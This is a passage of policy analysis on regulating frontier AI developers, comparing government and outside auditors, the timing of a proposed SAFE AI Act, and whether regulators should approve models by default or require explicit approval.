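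The same analysis raises a fair objection to a separate audit body. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government might test their models faster and more independently than a group of private assessors that doesn't yet exist. The SAFE AI Act takes roughly this approach. The main argument for using auditors outside government is that an administration may want good results for a company it favours or bad results for one it dislikes. Outside auditors who can publish their findings would make such results harder to arrange.

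Timing is also a problem. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later, in September 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. By comparison, OpenAI's models took about four months to go from failing the AI Security Institute's hardest network test to passing it every time.

A law can partly make up for a weak agency by specifying what happens when the agency doesn't decide in time. If a developer may release its model when the regulator hasn't responded within 30 days, an understaffed regulator will approve nearly everything by default. If the developer needs explicit approval, as under the MONITOR Act, the same regulator will delay nearly everything, including many harmless models. Requiring approval is safer, and it gives developers a reason to lobby for a regulator with enough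 staff, but also a reason to lobby against the law.
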